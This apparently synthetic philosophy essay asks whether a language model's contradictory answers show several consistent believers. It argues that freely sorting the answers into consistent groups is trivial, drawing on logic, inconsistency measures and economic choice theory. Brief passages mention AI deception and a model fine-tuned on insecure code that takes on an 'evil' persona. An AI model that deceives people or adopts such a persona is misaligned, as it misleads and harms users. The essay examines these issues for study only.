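# The objection that sorting inconsistent answers into consistent believers is trivial

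## Inconsistent answers and the proposal of many believers

A large language model is a neural network that has learned, from a large amount of text, to predict what comes next in a passage. Chatbots such as ChatGPT answer questions by making such predictions repeatedly. Their answers do not always agree. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) opens with the example of a model that can state that the Earth orbits the Sun and assert the opposite when playing Aristotle. Each answer fits what the user asked for, but they cannot both be true.

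The many-believers hypothesis claims that a model's inconsistent answers come from several believers, each of them consistent. A believer here is anything to which one attributes a set of beliefs, whether a whole model, a single conversation, a character, or a part of one of these. Suppose a model says that the Earth moves when it answers as an assistant, and that the Earth stands still when it answers as Aristotle. One might say that the model holds both beliefs and is confused, or that it holds neither and merely produces text. Under the many-believers hypothesis, the assistant and Aristotle are two separate believers, and neither contradicts himself. It is hard to say what evidence would count against this hypothesis.

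### Where the contradictions come from

Contradictory answers have at least four sources, the simplest of which is chance. At each step a model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software then draws one token from that distribution. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "yes" and 0.3 to "no" in reply to a question. If a user asks the identical question in ten fresh conversations, about three of the answers will contradict the other seven. How often this happens depends partly on the temperature, a setting that flattens or sharpens the distribution before the draw. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, report an argument by Keeling and Street that repeated trials are a poor measure of a model's confidence because the user's settings distort the count.

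Models can also give different answers to equivalent questions that are worded differently. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, regard this instability as "potentially the most serious threat" to the idea that models have beliefs and desires at all. It is not always obvious that two questions are equivalent, but in some cases one can prove it. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked models to make decisions that depend on an unknown fact, such as whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, and framed the same decision in several ways. One framing instructs the model to act whenever the probability is above 33 per cent. Another states that a missed case is twice as bad as a false alarm, and a third offers a bet at 2:1 odds. If *p* is the probability of disease, the second framing favours acting when 2*p* > 1 − *p*, or *p* > 1/3,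 and the bet has the same break-even point. A model that changes its decision between framings is therefore responding to the wording or to chance. Smolin and Wilder found such effects to be much rarer in the most capable models, so this kind of inconsistency is not a fixed property of language models.

The Aristotle case is different because the user has changed the context, and with it the kind of answer that would be fitting, rather than rewording the same question. A prompt condition is a feature of the input that can be specified without looking at the answers, such as a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), an assigned role, or the conversation so far. For some tests, Sturgeon and colleagues wrote a system prompt that gave a historical figure's identity, era, manner of speaking and limits of knowledge. For others, they named nobody and put up to 32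 first-person questions and answers about the figure's life before the test question. A model in the role of Darwin in 1882 will deny knowing anything about DNA.

Finally, what a model states can conflict with what it does. Smolin and Wilder give the example of a model that puts an event at 60 per cent and then refuses a bet on it at 2:1 odds. For a stake of one unit, the expected gain is 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 units, so a believer who meant the 60 per cent and wanted to win would take the bet. The refusal conflicts with the stated probability only under some assumption about what the model wants, since a model that wanted above all to avoid gambling could consistently refuse. A method that sorts only statements would miss this sort of conflict, because no two statements contradict each other.

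In practice, the sources of inconsistency mix. If a researcher asks a model a question plainly and then asks it to answer the same question as Aristotle, the answers may differ because of the role or because of random sampling. To tell which, she has to ask each version many times and compare the difference between versions with the variation within each. Millière and Buckner make a related point using cognitive science's distinction between performance (what a system does on a task) and competence (the underlying capacity). A system may perform poorly for reasons unrelated to the capacity being tested. Contradictory answers are evidence about belief only once the researcher has some idea of what produced them.

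### What attributing a belief is for

People attribute beliefs to one another mainly to explain and predict what they do. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing*, gives the example of ordinary conversation, where we ask a question because we want to know something and believe that the hearer may know it. Without that want or belief, the question would be hard to explain. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, observe that we explain and predict the complex behaviour of animals in the same way, and that we can do the same for language models if they have beliefs, desires and intentions.

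Goldstein and Levinstein mention two other reasons to care, moral status and safety. On one important view, a being can be harmed when its desires are frustrated. And the fear that AI systems will pursue goals in conflict with ours presupposes that they have goals and some view of how to reach them. Deception is perhaps the clearest case. A false statement deceives, in the ordinary sense, only if the speaker believes otherwise. So deciding how many believers there are partly settles whether the denial that the Earth moves is a sincere error or a performance, since that depends on who the speaker is and what that speaker believes.

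Much of the later dispute is about what it takes to have a belief. According to interpretationism, a system has certain beliefs if attributing them predicts its behaviour well enough. Smolin and Wilder quote a fuller version from Goldstein and Lederman, in which the interpreter attributes beliefs and desires together and assumes that the system is rational. The view descends from the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson. It does not require any particular internal state to correspond to a belief, and as Lederman and Mahowald stress, it does not require consciousness or intelligence either. Smolin and Wilder represent a model's degree of belief in some fact by a single number between 0 and 1. They point out that without limits on how this number translates into answers, it can encode any behaviour. Fitting the model's behaviour would then achieve little, so they impose limits. For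 instance, in a choice between two actions, the probability of choosing one of them must move in a single direction as the degree of belief rises.

Representationalists, among whom Goldstein and Levinstein include Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that successful prediction is not enough for belief. The system must also have an internal state that carries the belief's content and plays the right causal role. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, illustrate the difference with a user who mentions a piece of personal information that the model refers to later in the conversation. An interpretationist may say straight away that something in the model formed a belief and used it. A representationalist might agree, but would also look for a representation of that information at work in the processing. Millière and Buckner describe such a search, using the example of grammatical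 number. Researchers first train a simple classifier to read from the model's internal activity whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, which shows that the information is present. They then remove the information and check whether the model starts to get its verbs wrong. If it does, the model was using the information. A full theory must also explain how the state could be mistaken, since a belief can be false. Instability raises a difficulty for representationalists too. Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether an internal representation that does not steadily guide behaviour from one prompt to the next can count as a belief.

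In the Aristotle case, an interpretationist asks whether attributing an Earth-centred astronomy predicts what the model produces next in that role. A representationalist asks whether anything has changed inside the model or only in its output.

### One believer, none, or several

If a model's answers still contradict each other after a researcher has ruled out chance, she may conclude that the model is a single believer with conflicting beliefs. Smolin and Wilder note that people also respond to framing, act against their stated beliefs and violate the axioms of probability, and nobody infers that people believe nothing. Alternatively, the model may be a single believer whose beliefs are consistent. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that a model might have a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and that its outputs vary because it does not always say what it believes.

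She may instead conclude that there is no believer. Lederman and Mahowald develop such a position, which they call bibliotechnism, to see how far they can defend it. On this position, a language model is a cultural technology, like a library or a printing press, that transmits what people have written and has no beliefs, desires or intentions of its own. A library may hold two books that contradict each other about the Earth, but we don't conclude that the library believes either one.

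The many-believers hypothesis is the remaining option, and its versions differ on what the believers are. Goldstein and Levinstein consider the idea that each session with a model produces a separate agent, so the agent that writes poetry on Monday and the one that plays chess on Tuesday have different beliefs and desires. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we interact with a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. Beckmann and Butlin defend a similar candidate, the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs through one conversation, regardless of the hardware it runs on. They also introduce two views on which personas help determine where one mind ends and another begins.

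These versions do not always give the same number of believers. If a user asks about the Earth in one conversation and summons Aristotle in another, there are two virtual instances, and each may be consistent. If the user does both in a single conversation, there is only one virtual instance, and it contains the contradiction. On a view that separates believers by persona, there could still be two believers, but only if this Aristotle is a persona and not merely a role. A role is a character that a model plays because the context asks for it, possibly only on the surface. A persona is a stable profile of dispositions that can be identified again in other contexts. Beckmann and Butlin give an example of a persona: training a model further on a narrow task, such as writing insecure computer code, can give it a broadly coherent "evil" character that appears in unrelated conversations. Usage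 varies, and Sturgeon and colleagues also apply the word "persona" to their historical characters, while asking how deep those characters go.

It is easy to see why people find several believers plausible. Models learn from text by a great many authors, who disagree with one another. A passage by a modern astronomer and one by a medieval commentator on Aristotle are likely to continue differently, so a system that predicts both well has to pick up on who is writing. Sturgeon and colleagues describe a recent proposal by Marks and others, the persona selection model, which builds on this idea. On this model, training on text inclines a system to embody the writer of the passage it is given, so it constantly selects the character that best suits the context. Developers then train it further to make one character, the helpful assistant, its default. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has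 published a document describing the character and values it is aiming for.

None of this shows that the characters believe anything. The earlier simulators framework also described models as able to play many different characters. Beckmann and Butlin remark that one could take it to mean that there are no individuals, only a model quite unlike a person and some short-lived products of role-play.

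### The worry about sorting

A set of statements is consistent if they could all be true together. A partition sorts the answers into groups so that each answer falls in exactly one group. The worry is that one can always partition a model's contradictory answers into consistent sets, provided that no single answer contradicts itself, and then call each set a believer. If this works whatever answers the model gives, the many-believers hypothesis may rule out nothing.

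A defender of the hypothesis can reply by accepting one or more of four kinds of constraint on the sorting. She can keep the number of believers small, in the spirit of Goldstein and Lederman, who, according to Beckmann and Butlin, want coherent and fairly simple sets of beliefs without dividing the system too finely. She can tie each believer to a stable prompt condition, so that an answer belongs to Aristotle because the user asked for Aristotle, not because it puts the Earth at the centre. She can demand counterfactual robustness, meaning that a believer must hold up in circumstances the original test did not include, such as a challenge, a rewording or new evidence. Or she can require representations inside the model that match the beliefs she has assigned, which would rule out an Aristotle who exists only in the transcript.

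## Why inconsistent answers can always be sorted into consistent groups

All four constraints respond to the same objection, which is aimed at free partitions. In a free partition, the researcher sorts the answers after seeing them, and the only rule is that each group must be consistent. The objection is that such a sorting nearly always exists, often needs only two groups, and is one of many that work equally well, so its existence is no evidence of several believers. The literature on language models does not seem to contain a standard statement of this objection, but related ideas appear elsewhere, such as theorems in economics about choice with several selves and arguments in philosophy that almost any physical system can count as computing. The underlying logic is elementary, and logicians worked it out decades ago for other purposes.

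### One group for each answer

Suppose a researcher has a thousand answers from a model, and many of them conflict. She can put each answer in its own group. If no answer contradicts itself, every group is consistent, and she can call each of the thousand groups a believer. Makaś (2016), in *A Certain Version of Preservationism*, proves more generally that a finite set of statements can be sorted into consistent groups if and only if no statement in the set contradicts itself.

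The one exception is an answer of the form "*p* and not *p*". If a model gives "the Earth moves" and "the Earth does not move" as separate answers, we can assign them to different believers. If it joins them in a single answer, no consistent believer can hold that answer. Jennings and Schotch complained in *The Preservation of Coherence* (1984) that the standard theory of inference tends to obliterate this distinction. In classical logic, every statement follows from a contradiction, whether the contradiction lies within one premise or between two.

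Whether an answer can be assigned to a consistent believer depends on what counts as one answer. A chatbot's reply may run to several paragraphs, and the fourth may contradict the first. If the researcher counts the whole reply as one answer, it belongs to no consistent believer. But she can also split it into sentences and sort those, and if a sentence joins two contradictory claims with "and", she can split that too.

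Whether the answers can always be sorted also depends on which logic she uses, since Makaś defines consistency relative to a chosen logic. Suppose a model answers that 7 × 8 = 54. Propositional logic deals only with how words like "and", "or", "not" and "if" combine statements, so it treats this answer as a single unanalysed statement, which is consistent. If the standard of consistency includes arithmetic, the answer is inconsistent by itself, and no consistent group can contain it. The many-believers hypothesis would then rule out some answers, but it should not rule out this one, because people often get multiplication wrong and a hypothesis about belief should not imply that they can't.

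### Two groups for any number of contradictions

Giving each of a thousand answers its own believer would convince nobody, but the number of believers can usually be much smaller. Suppose the model has answered both yes and no to each of *m* questions that are logically independent, meaning that any combination of answers to them could be true. Examples are whether the Earth moves, whether species change and whether a vacuum can exist. The researcher picks one answer to each question and assigns these to one believer, then assigns the remaining answers to another. Both sets are consistent because the questions are independent, so two believers are enough for any *m*.

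The number of believers needed depends on whether the questions are independent. Suppose a model has answered both yes and no when asked whether Canberra is the capital of Australia, and has done the same for Sydney and Melbourne. If a country has only one capital, the three yeses exclude one another and must go to three different believers. Jennings and Schotch give the example of "*p* and *q*", "*q* but not *p*" and "*p* but not *q*", no two of which could be true together. Questions with numerical answers can require even more believers. A model that gives twelve different figures for a city's population on a given date needs twelve. The number of believers needed is always at least the size of the largest collection of answers that exclude one another. It is never more than the number of answers, a point Brunet and Payette make about finite sets in general in *An Evidence Logic Perspective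 on Schotch-Jennings Forcing*.

If a questionnaire consists entirely of independent yes/no questions, two consistent believers are always enough to account for the answers, even if the model contradicts itself on every question.

### Many sortings of the same answers

Suppose the model has answered both yes and no to two questions, whether the Earth moves and whether species change. The four answers can be sorted into two consistent believers in two ways. The obvious way has a modern believer, who holds that the Earth moves and species change, and Aristotle, who holds that the Earth stands still and species are fixed. The other has one believer who holds that the Earth moves and species are fixed, as many seventeenth-century astronomers did, and another who holds that the Earth stands still and species change. All four believers are consistent, so consistency doesn't favor either sorting.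 If the one with Aristotle seems right, that is because of what we know about Aristotle.

The number of sortings grows quickly with the number of questions. One believer answers yes to question one. For each of the other *m* − 1 questions, that believer can have either the yes or the no, and the other believer gets the remaining answer. That makes 2^(*m*−1) ways to divide the answers between two believers, which is 512 for ten questions and 524,288 for twenty. Makaś works through an example with two conflicts and finds two sortings, which matches the formula. Allowing more than two believers adds more sortings. The four answers about the Earth and species have seven consistent partitions: two with two groups, four with three groups, and one with four groups.

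Answers that conflict with nothing add to the problem. If the model always says that Paris is the capital of France, that answer could go to either believer. Adding five such answers to the ten contested questions raises the number of two-believer sortings from 512 to 16,384. Makaś's definition allows groups to overlap, so both believers could share the belief about Paris, but then each uncontested answer has three possible places instead of two.

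Makaś also asks which statements stay together in every sorting that uses the fewest groups. In his example with two conflicts, no two statements do. The only thing these sortings have in common is that each answer belongs to some believer. This is awkward for anyone who wants to find believers by looking for consistency, because a believer is supposed to have a body of beliefs, where knowing some of them tells us something about the others.

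The contradictions so far have been between pairs of answers. Consider three answers of the form "*p*", "if *p* then *q*" and "not *q*", based on an old argument against the motion of the Earth:

- The Earth turns.
- If the Earth turns, a stone dropped from a tower lands well to the west of it.
- A stone dropped from a tower does not land well to the west of it.

Any two of these answers can be true together, provided "if" is read as in propositional logic, where the conditional is false only when the Earth turns and the stone does not land well to the west. All three cannot be true together, since the first two imply that the stone lands well to the west, which contradicts the third. Two believers are therefore enough, and there are three ways to divide the answers between them, because any one of the three can be assigned to a believer on its own.

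| One believer holds | and so must accept that | The other believer holds |
|---|---|---|
| The Earth turns; the conditional | the stone lands well to the west | The stone does not land well to the west |
| The conditional; the stone does not land well to the west | the Earth does not turn | The Earth turns |
| The Earth turns; the stone does not land well to the west | the conditional is false | The conditional |

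The transcript is the same in every row, but the believers differ a great deal. The middle row contains an ancient opponent of the Earth's motion, and the bottom row contains someone whose views on it resemble a modern physicist's. These two would give opposite answers if asked whether the Earth turns.

A test that compares answers two at a time will miss a contradiction that arises only among three or more. Kuhlmann, Gessler and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of SAT-Based and ASP-Based Algorithms for Inconsistency Measurement*, give an example about sunny and cloudy weather, and describe the conflict as more hidden than a flat contradiction because it takes all three statements to produce it. *Incoherent by Design?* (2026) put three moral questions about each scenario to language models, translated the replies into logical statements and compared them in pairs. This procedure would miss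 a contradiction that arose only when all three replies were taken together. *Introducing Verification Task of Set Consistency with Set-Consistency Energy Networks* (2025) sets out the alternative, which is to check whole sets of statements at once.

People's beliefs can have the same structure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) describes the paradox of the preface, in which a writer believes each claim in her carefully researched book, but also believes that at least one is false, since no complex book is free of error. If the book makes 100 independent claims, she has 101 beliefs that cannot all be true, although any 100 of them could be. One can divide them between two consistent believers in 2^100 − 1 ways (more than 10^30), even though they all belong to one writer, who may well be rational.

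### What the number of groups measures

Logicians use the smallest number of consistent groups to measure contradiction. In classical logic, every statement follows from contradictory premises, so it doesn't help a researcher who has contradictory data and still needs to draw conclusions from it. One response, which Makaś traces to Schotch and Jennings's *Inference and necessity* (1980), is to sort the premises into consistent groups and reason within the groups. The smallest number of groups needed is the premises' level of incoherence. In Jennings and Schotch's 1984 paper, a set containing only logical truths has level 0, any other consistent set has level 1, and a set has level *n* if one can divide it into *n* sets of level 1 but no fewer. Taken together, the model's opposing answers to the ten questions have level 2, and so do the three statements about the stone.

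Schotch and Jennings knew that the smallest sorting is often not unique. Their remedy, as Brunet and Payette explain, is to accept a conclusion only if every smallest sorting has some group that implies it. They call this relation forcing. It lets a researcher draw conclusions from contradictory data without deciding which of 512 sortings is correct, or assuming that any of them is. Someone who says that the groups are believers can't avoid the question this way. If there really are two believers in the model, then there is a fact about which of them believes what, and at most one of the 512 sortings is correct.

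Thimm (2015), in *Towards Large-scale Inconsistency Measurement*, reaches the same count in another way. He uses complete descriptions of how things might be, each of which makes every basic statement either true or false. No single description makes every statement in a contradictory set true, but with several descriptions, each statement may be true in at least one. Thimm's measure is the smallest number of descriptions needed for this, minus one, so a consistent set scores zero. Statements that are true in the same description form a consistent group, and he proves that the smallest number of descriptions equals the smallest number of groups. He designed the measure for large bodies of data that software reads one statement at a time. Kuhlmann and colleagues list other uses of inconsistency measures, including maintaining database quality and analysing conflicts in news reports. If the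 entries in a database need two consistent groups, somebody should check the entries, but nobody would infer that the database contains two believers.

Other measures give different numbers for the same answers. One that Thimm discusses counts the smallest contradictory subsets. For ten questions answered both yes and no, there are ten of these, one for each question. Another, in *Computing Inconsistency Measures Under Differential Privacy* (2025), counts the maximal consistent subsets, which are the consistent sets that would become contradictory if any other answer were added. There are 1,024 of these, because each contains one answer to every question and there are 2^10 ways to choose the answers. So the same twenty answers yield 2, 10 or 1,024, depending on the measure. All three numbers are correct descriptions of the contradiction, but it would take a further argument to show that one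 of them is also the number of believers.

Another reason to doubt that the level counts believers is that adding statements to a set can raise its level but never lower it. Suppose a model gives twelve figures for a city's population because the software is sampling from a spread of probabilities. A researcher who asks another hundred times will probably collect more figures, and she will need a new believer for each new one. A longer search can also find believers who were there all along, but here the number rises because she keeps drawing from the same distribution, as it would if she were throwing dice with enough sides.

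Rescher and Manor (1970) already saw the need for a further criterion in *On inference from inconsistent premisses*. They considered what one should conclude from a set of inconsistent premises, given its maximal consistent subsets. If one accepts whatever follows from at least one subset, the conclusions can contradict each other. If one accepts only what follows from all of them, too few conclusions remain. Consistency only identifies the candidate subsets, so Rescher and Manor prefer some to others on a separate, stated ground and accept what follows from all the preferred ones. Much of their paper is about what that ground might be, with applications such as conflicting reports.

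Sometimes we know who the believers are before we do any sorting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Polish logician Jaśkowski published the first formal logic designed to tolerate contradictions. His 1948 system started from a discussion whose participants are each consistent but disagree with one another. An assertion holds in the discussion if it is true according to at least one participant. This looks much like the many-believers hypothesis, but Jaśkowski takes the participants as given. We can tell that two people are in a room without comparing their opinions, and we would still count two if they agreed about everything. In a free partition, the only reason to count two believers is that the answers conflict.

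Beliefs can sometimes be sorted into consistent groups even when we know that there is only one believer. The Encyclopedia gives the example of Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which an electron orbits the nucleus without radiating energy. The theory also relied on Maxwell's equations, which imply that such an electron must radiate. Some logicians have reconstructed Bohr's reasoning by dividing the theory into consistent chunks and letting only certain information pass between them. This may well be a good account of how he avoided absurd conclusions, but nobody takes it to show that Bohr was more than one believer.

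### What contradictory answers can support

The objection also has a probabilistic version. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Evidence supports one hypothesis over a rival if the first has the higher likelihood, and the ratio of the two likelihoods measures how strong the support is.

Suppose the researcher asks the model ten independent yes/no questions twice each, in fresh conversations. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, possible patterns of answers. If the many-believers hypothesis doesn't limit the number of believers or specify which one answers when, it is compatible with every pattern and gives no reason to expect one more than another. It is therefore natural to assign each pattern the same probability, 1/1,048,576. Flipping a fair coin for each answer would produce each pattern with that same probability, so the likelihood ratio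 between several believers and the coin is 1, whatever the answers are.

A defender might object that she never agreed to those equal probabilities. If she gives no probabilities, the hypothesis has no likelihood and cannot gain support in this way. She could instead say that some patterns are more likely than others, perhaps because the same believer usually stays in charge for a whole conversation. That is a good reply, but it adds a rule, so she is no longer defending a free partition.

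Contradictory answers are still evidence against some hypotheses. They refute the hypothesis that the model is one consistent believer who always says what it believes, and they can also count against weaker ones. For example, a single believer might have a fixed opinion on each question but answer with the opposite of its opinion one time in ten. If the researcher has no idea beforehand what its opinions are, the probability that both answers to a question are yes is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, and the same holds for no. A yes followed by a no has probability 0.09, as does a no followed by a yes. Under the free partition, as with the coin, each of these four outcomes has probability 0.25. If the model's two answers match on nine questions and conflict on one, the evidence favours the single believer over the free partition by (0.41/0.25)^9 × (0.09/0.25), or about 31 to 1. If they conflict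 on all ten, the evidence favours the free partition by about 27,000 to 1.

The coin matches the second number exactly, so that number is less impressive than it looks. A researcher who compared only the single believer with the many believers would find overwhelming evidence that the model is not a single believer with a 10 per cent error rate. She would wrongly conclude that this was overwhelming evidence for many believers, when a lot of other explanations remain possible, including some that involve no believers.

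### Unfalsifiable, or fitted after the fact

Two complaints here are easy to confuse. One is that the many-believers hypothesis is unfalsifiable in principle, which is true if there is no limit on the number of groups. Whenever a new answer contradicts every existing believer, the researcher can assign it to a new believer, in a group of its own. Leaving aside answers that contradict themselves, no experiment of any size could count against the hypothesis.

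The other complaint is that the researcher fitted the sorting to the answers after the fact. This applies to particular sortings, such as the claim that one believer holds the conditional about the stone and denies that stones land to the west, while another holds that the Earth turns. That claim is falsifiable because it has consequences beyond the original three answers. For example, the believer who holds the conditional ought to deny that the Earth turns. But the researcher cannot count those three answers as a success for her sorting, because she chose it to fit them and two other sortings also fit them.

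Investigations often begin by fitting a hypothesis to old data and then testing it on new data. Here, new data will only help if the researcher can tell which believer is answering. Suppose she asks again whether the Earth turns and the model says yes. If she expected to hear from the believer who holds the conditional, this counts against her sorting. But if nothing settles who was answering, she can say that it was the other believer. Assigning new answers by their content in this way makes her hypothesis unfalsifiable. She needs a rule that assigns each answer to a believer before anyone has read it.

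Smolin and Wilder ran an experiment with this feature. They let a model reason in writing about a decision, then branched it into several copies that continued separately from the same reasoning. They elicited beliefs independently from copies along a common branch and measured how similar those beliefs were. Each copy's history determined its branch, so no answer could be moved to another branch because it fit better there. They found that the models' beliefs changed meaningfully during deliberation, and concluded that it will sometimes be useful to distinguish the beliefs of individual instances from those of the base model. If deliberation had not changed the beliefs, the case for treating the instances separately would have been weaker.

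A rule of this kind also changes the arithmetic. Suppose the researcher asks her ten questions once of the assistant and once of the model in the role of Aristotle. She writes down all twenty answers in advance, giving each a probability of 0.9. If all twenty come out as she wrote, the likelihood of her hypothesis is 0.9^20, or about 0.12, which is some 127,000 times the likelihood of the coin. If she gets half of them wrong, her hypothesis does far worse than the coin. (Even a complete success would leave open whether Aristotle believes anything, since a good actor's lines are predictable too.)

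A cap on the number of believers deals with only one of the two complaints. If the researcher says there are at most two believers, her hypothesis is falsifiable, and the model that named three capitals of Australia is a counterexample. But she still has 512 ways to divide ten contradictions between two believers.

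## First constraint: keep the number of believers small

The obvious way to restrict how answers are sorted is to limit the number of believers. The researcher might set a maximum in advance, or add a believer only when it explains enough answers that the others don't. A maximum of two still rules out no combination of answers to independent yes/no questions. It is more restrictive when the answers constrain one another, and economists have worked out how restrictive it is when the answers are choices.

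### Several preferences in one chooser

Economists usually explain a person's choices with a single preference ordering, which ranks all the options from best to worst. She picks the highest-ranked option from any menu. If she picks steak from a menu of steak, chicken and frog's legs, she must also pick steak from a menu of just steak and chicken, because removing the frog's legs does not change how the other two rank. Economists call this requirement the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

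Kalai, Rubinstein and Spiegler (2002), in *Rationalizing Choice Functions by Multiple Rationales*, discuss a diner who chooses chicken when the menu has only steak and chicken, but steak when it also has frog's legs. Perhaps he takes frog's legs as a sign that the kitchen cooks steak well. No single preference ordering explains both choices, but two do if one applies whenever frog's legs are on the menu and the other applies whenever they are not. The paper's general question is how many orderings are needed to explain all of someone's choices if a different ordering may govern each menu.

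The economists' version of giving each answer its own believer is to give each option its own ordering. *N* orderings, each with a different option at the top, are always enough to explain a diner's choices among *N* options. If the diner chooses chicken from some menu, the ordering with chicken at the top explains it, whatever else was on the menu.

A slightly cleverer construction needs only *N* − 1 orderings. It uses an option *b* that the diner did not choose from the full menu. For each other option, it includes an ordering that puts that option first and *b* second. If he chose something other than *b* from a menu, the ordering with that option first explains the choice. If he chose *b*, the menu was not the full one, so it lacked some option *x*. The ordering with *x* first and *b* second explains the choice, because *b* is the best option available.

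Kalai and colleagues also prove that the proportion of all possible patterns of choice that fewer than *N* − 1 orderings can explain tends to zero as *N* grows. Their proof shows that it is at most about 1 in 600 for 20 options and less than 1 in 10^200 for 30. So with 30 options, a theory that allows 29 orderings excludes nothing, but lowering the limit to 28 excludes almost every pattern.

These figures assume that the researcher has seen a choice from every possible menu, and 20 options make more than a million menus. If she saw choices from only fifty menus, she would catch far fewer violations. Still, an ordering of the options determines the choice from every menu, whereas a belief about vacuums implies nothing about species. Asking a language model to choose among the same ten policies in many combinations would therefore be a much stricter test of a limit on its number of believers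 than a questionnaire of unrelated items.

In this model, a single preference determines the choice from each menu. Ambrus and Rozen (2015), in *Rationalising Choice with Multi-self Models*, instead consider selves whose preferences are combined into a joint decision. They show that even when the researcher specifies exactly how the selves combine, such a theory typically has no testable implications unless she also restricts the number of selves. The number of violations of independence that the theory is guaranteed to accommodate grows linearly with the number of selves. They conclude that researchers need reliable information about how many selves there are. For a language model, that information would have to come from somewhere other than the contradictory answers.

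### How many kinds of milk drinker

Crawford and Pendakur (2013), in *How many types are there?*, looked for the smallest number of preferences needed to explain real purchases. According to Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, their data show how much of six kinds of milk each of 500 Danish households bought in a month, and at what prices. Crawford and Pendakur sorted the households into groups so that a single preference could explain all the purchases in each group.

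A theorem by the economist Sydney Afriat, which *Revealed Rationality* (2026) explains, gives a test for whether a single preference could account for a group's purchases. Someone who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another shows that she likes the first at least as much. The purchases are consistent with a single preference if and only if, whenever a chain of these comparisons ranks basket A at least as high as basket B, nobody in the group bought B when A would have cost less. *Revealed Rationality* proposes using the same test on language models by giving a model a role, prices and an income, and asking it to divide the money between goods.

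Crawford and Pendakur found that four or five types were enough to account for all 500 observations, where a free sorting could have used up to 500 types. Cosaert's *What Types are There?* (2019) represents a closely related problem as a graph. It draws a dot for each person and a line between any two people whose choices conflict, then colours the dots so that no line joins two of the same colour. The smallest number of colours needed is the smallest number of types, at least when all the conflicts are between pairs.

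The 500 households were 500 choosers, however few types they fell into. If a researcher sorted a model's answers in the same way and found five groups, five would be only a lower limit on the number of different sets of beliefs needed to explain the answers.

### Paying for each preference

An exact fit has a cost of its own, because people make mistakes. Someone with a single stable preference who occasionally picks up the wrong carton will produce a few purchases that contradict the rest, and a method that must explain every purchase will invent new preferences to explain the mistakes. Liang's alternative is to let some purchases go unexplained. For each number of preferences *k*, let ε(*k*) be the smallest number of observations that *k* preferences leave unexplained. She chooses the *k* that minimises

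*k* + λε(*k*),

where λ sets the exchange rate. A further preference is worth adding only if it explains more than 1/λ additional observations. When λ is very small, the method settles for one preference and treats everything else as error. When λ is greater than 1, it adds preferences until nothing remains unexplained, as Kalai and colleagues do.

Applied to the milk data, taking Crawford and Pendakur's approximate figures as exact, Liang's results imply the following.

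| Preferences allowed | Purchases unexplained | Purchases explained by the last preference added |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 321 |
| 2 | 79 | 100 |
| 3 | 26 | 53 |
| 4 | 8 | 18 |
| 5 | 0 | 8 |

The fifth preference explains only eight purchases out of 500. Liang counts a preference only if it explains more purchases than roughly the number of errors one should expect. If households buy the wrong milk at least 1.6 per cent of the time, one should expect eight or more errors, so she regards the fifth preference as fitted to noise. At an error rate of 5 per cent, a preference must explain more than about 25 purchases, and three preferences remain. Two remain at 15 per cent, and one above 20 per cent. The same purchases therefore support any number of types from one to five, depending on how often one thinks people fail to buy what they prefer.

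A researcher who studies language models can repeat each question in fresh conversations to estimate the noise before counting believers. Crawford and Pendakur could not do this with households, because each household lived through a given month only once.

Liang proves that, with enough observations, her method recovers the true number of preferences, provided that errors are rare and the preferences are few and lead to sufficiently different choices. The last condition matters. Suppose someone has three preferences over hot drinks:

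- tea, then coffee, then cocoa
- tea, then cocoa, then coffee
- cocoa, then coffee, then tea

Every choice that follows from the second preference also follows from the first or the third. If the menu includes tea, the first and second preferences both lead to tea. Between coffee and cocoa, the second and third both lead to cocoa. Two preferences will therefore explain all the choices the researcher observes, however many there are, and she will never discover that there are three. Even knowing the right number would not settle what the preferences are. Liang shows that no set of three or more orderings can be identified from choices alone, so limiting the number does not solve the problem of rival sortings.

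The number of believers also depends on how strictly the researcher defines consistency. *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) sorts whole language models, rather than the answers of one model, into types whose choices a single preference could explain. The strictness of the test ranges from 0, which imposes no restriction and so puts all the models in one type, to 1, which allows no departure from consistency. A count of types therefore means little without the strictness used to find them.

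### Believers measured in bits

In Liang's method, the researcher has to decide how many unexplained answers justify one extra preference. Another approach measures everything in the same unit, the length of the message needed to describe all the answers exactly. Adding believers lengthens the message because it has to include what each of them believes, but this may shorten the description of the answers by more than it adds.

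Suppose a researcher asks a model 100 independent yes/no questions under each of 10 prompts, and wants to send the 1,000 answers to a colleague who already has the questions and prompts. Assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same question under the same prompt, that each answer, each belief and each choice between two believers takes one bit to send, and that the colleague knows which method the researcher is using to describe the answers.

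She could list the answers, which takes 1,000 bits. Or she could describe two believers who disagree about all 100 questions. Listing their beliefs takes 200 bits, and labeling each answer with the believer who gave it takes another 1,000 if the labels can be chosen freely, for a total of 1,200. (She could leave out the second believer's list, because it is the reverse of the first, but the total would still be 1,100.) This description can fit any answers, because on every question one believer says yes and the other says no. The labels are the answers in another form, since if the first believer says yes to everything, labeling an answer "first believer" is the same as recording a "yes".

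Now suppose she allows only one label per prompt. The beliefs still take 200 bits, but the labels take 10, so the message is 210 bits long. It is correct only if all 100 answers under each prompt match the same believer.

| Description | Beliefs | Labels | Total bits | What it can fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list of answers | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | any answers |
| Two believers, label on every answer | 200 | 1,000 | 1,200 | any answers |
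| Two believers, label on every prompt | 200 | 10 | 210 | at most 1 pattern in 2^790 |

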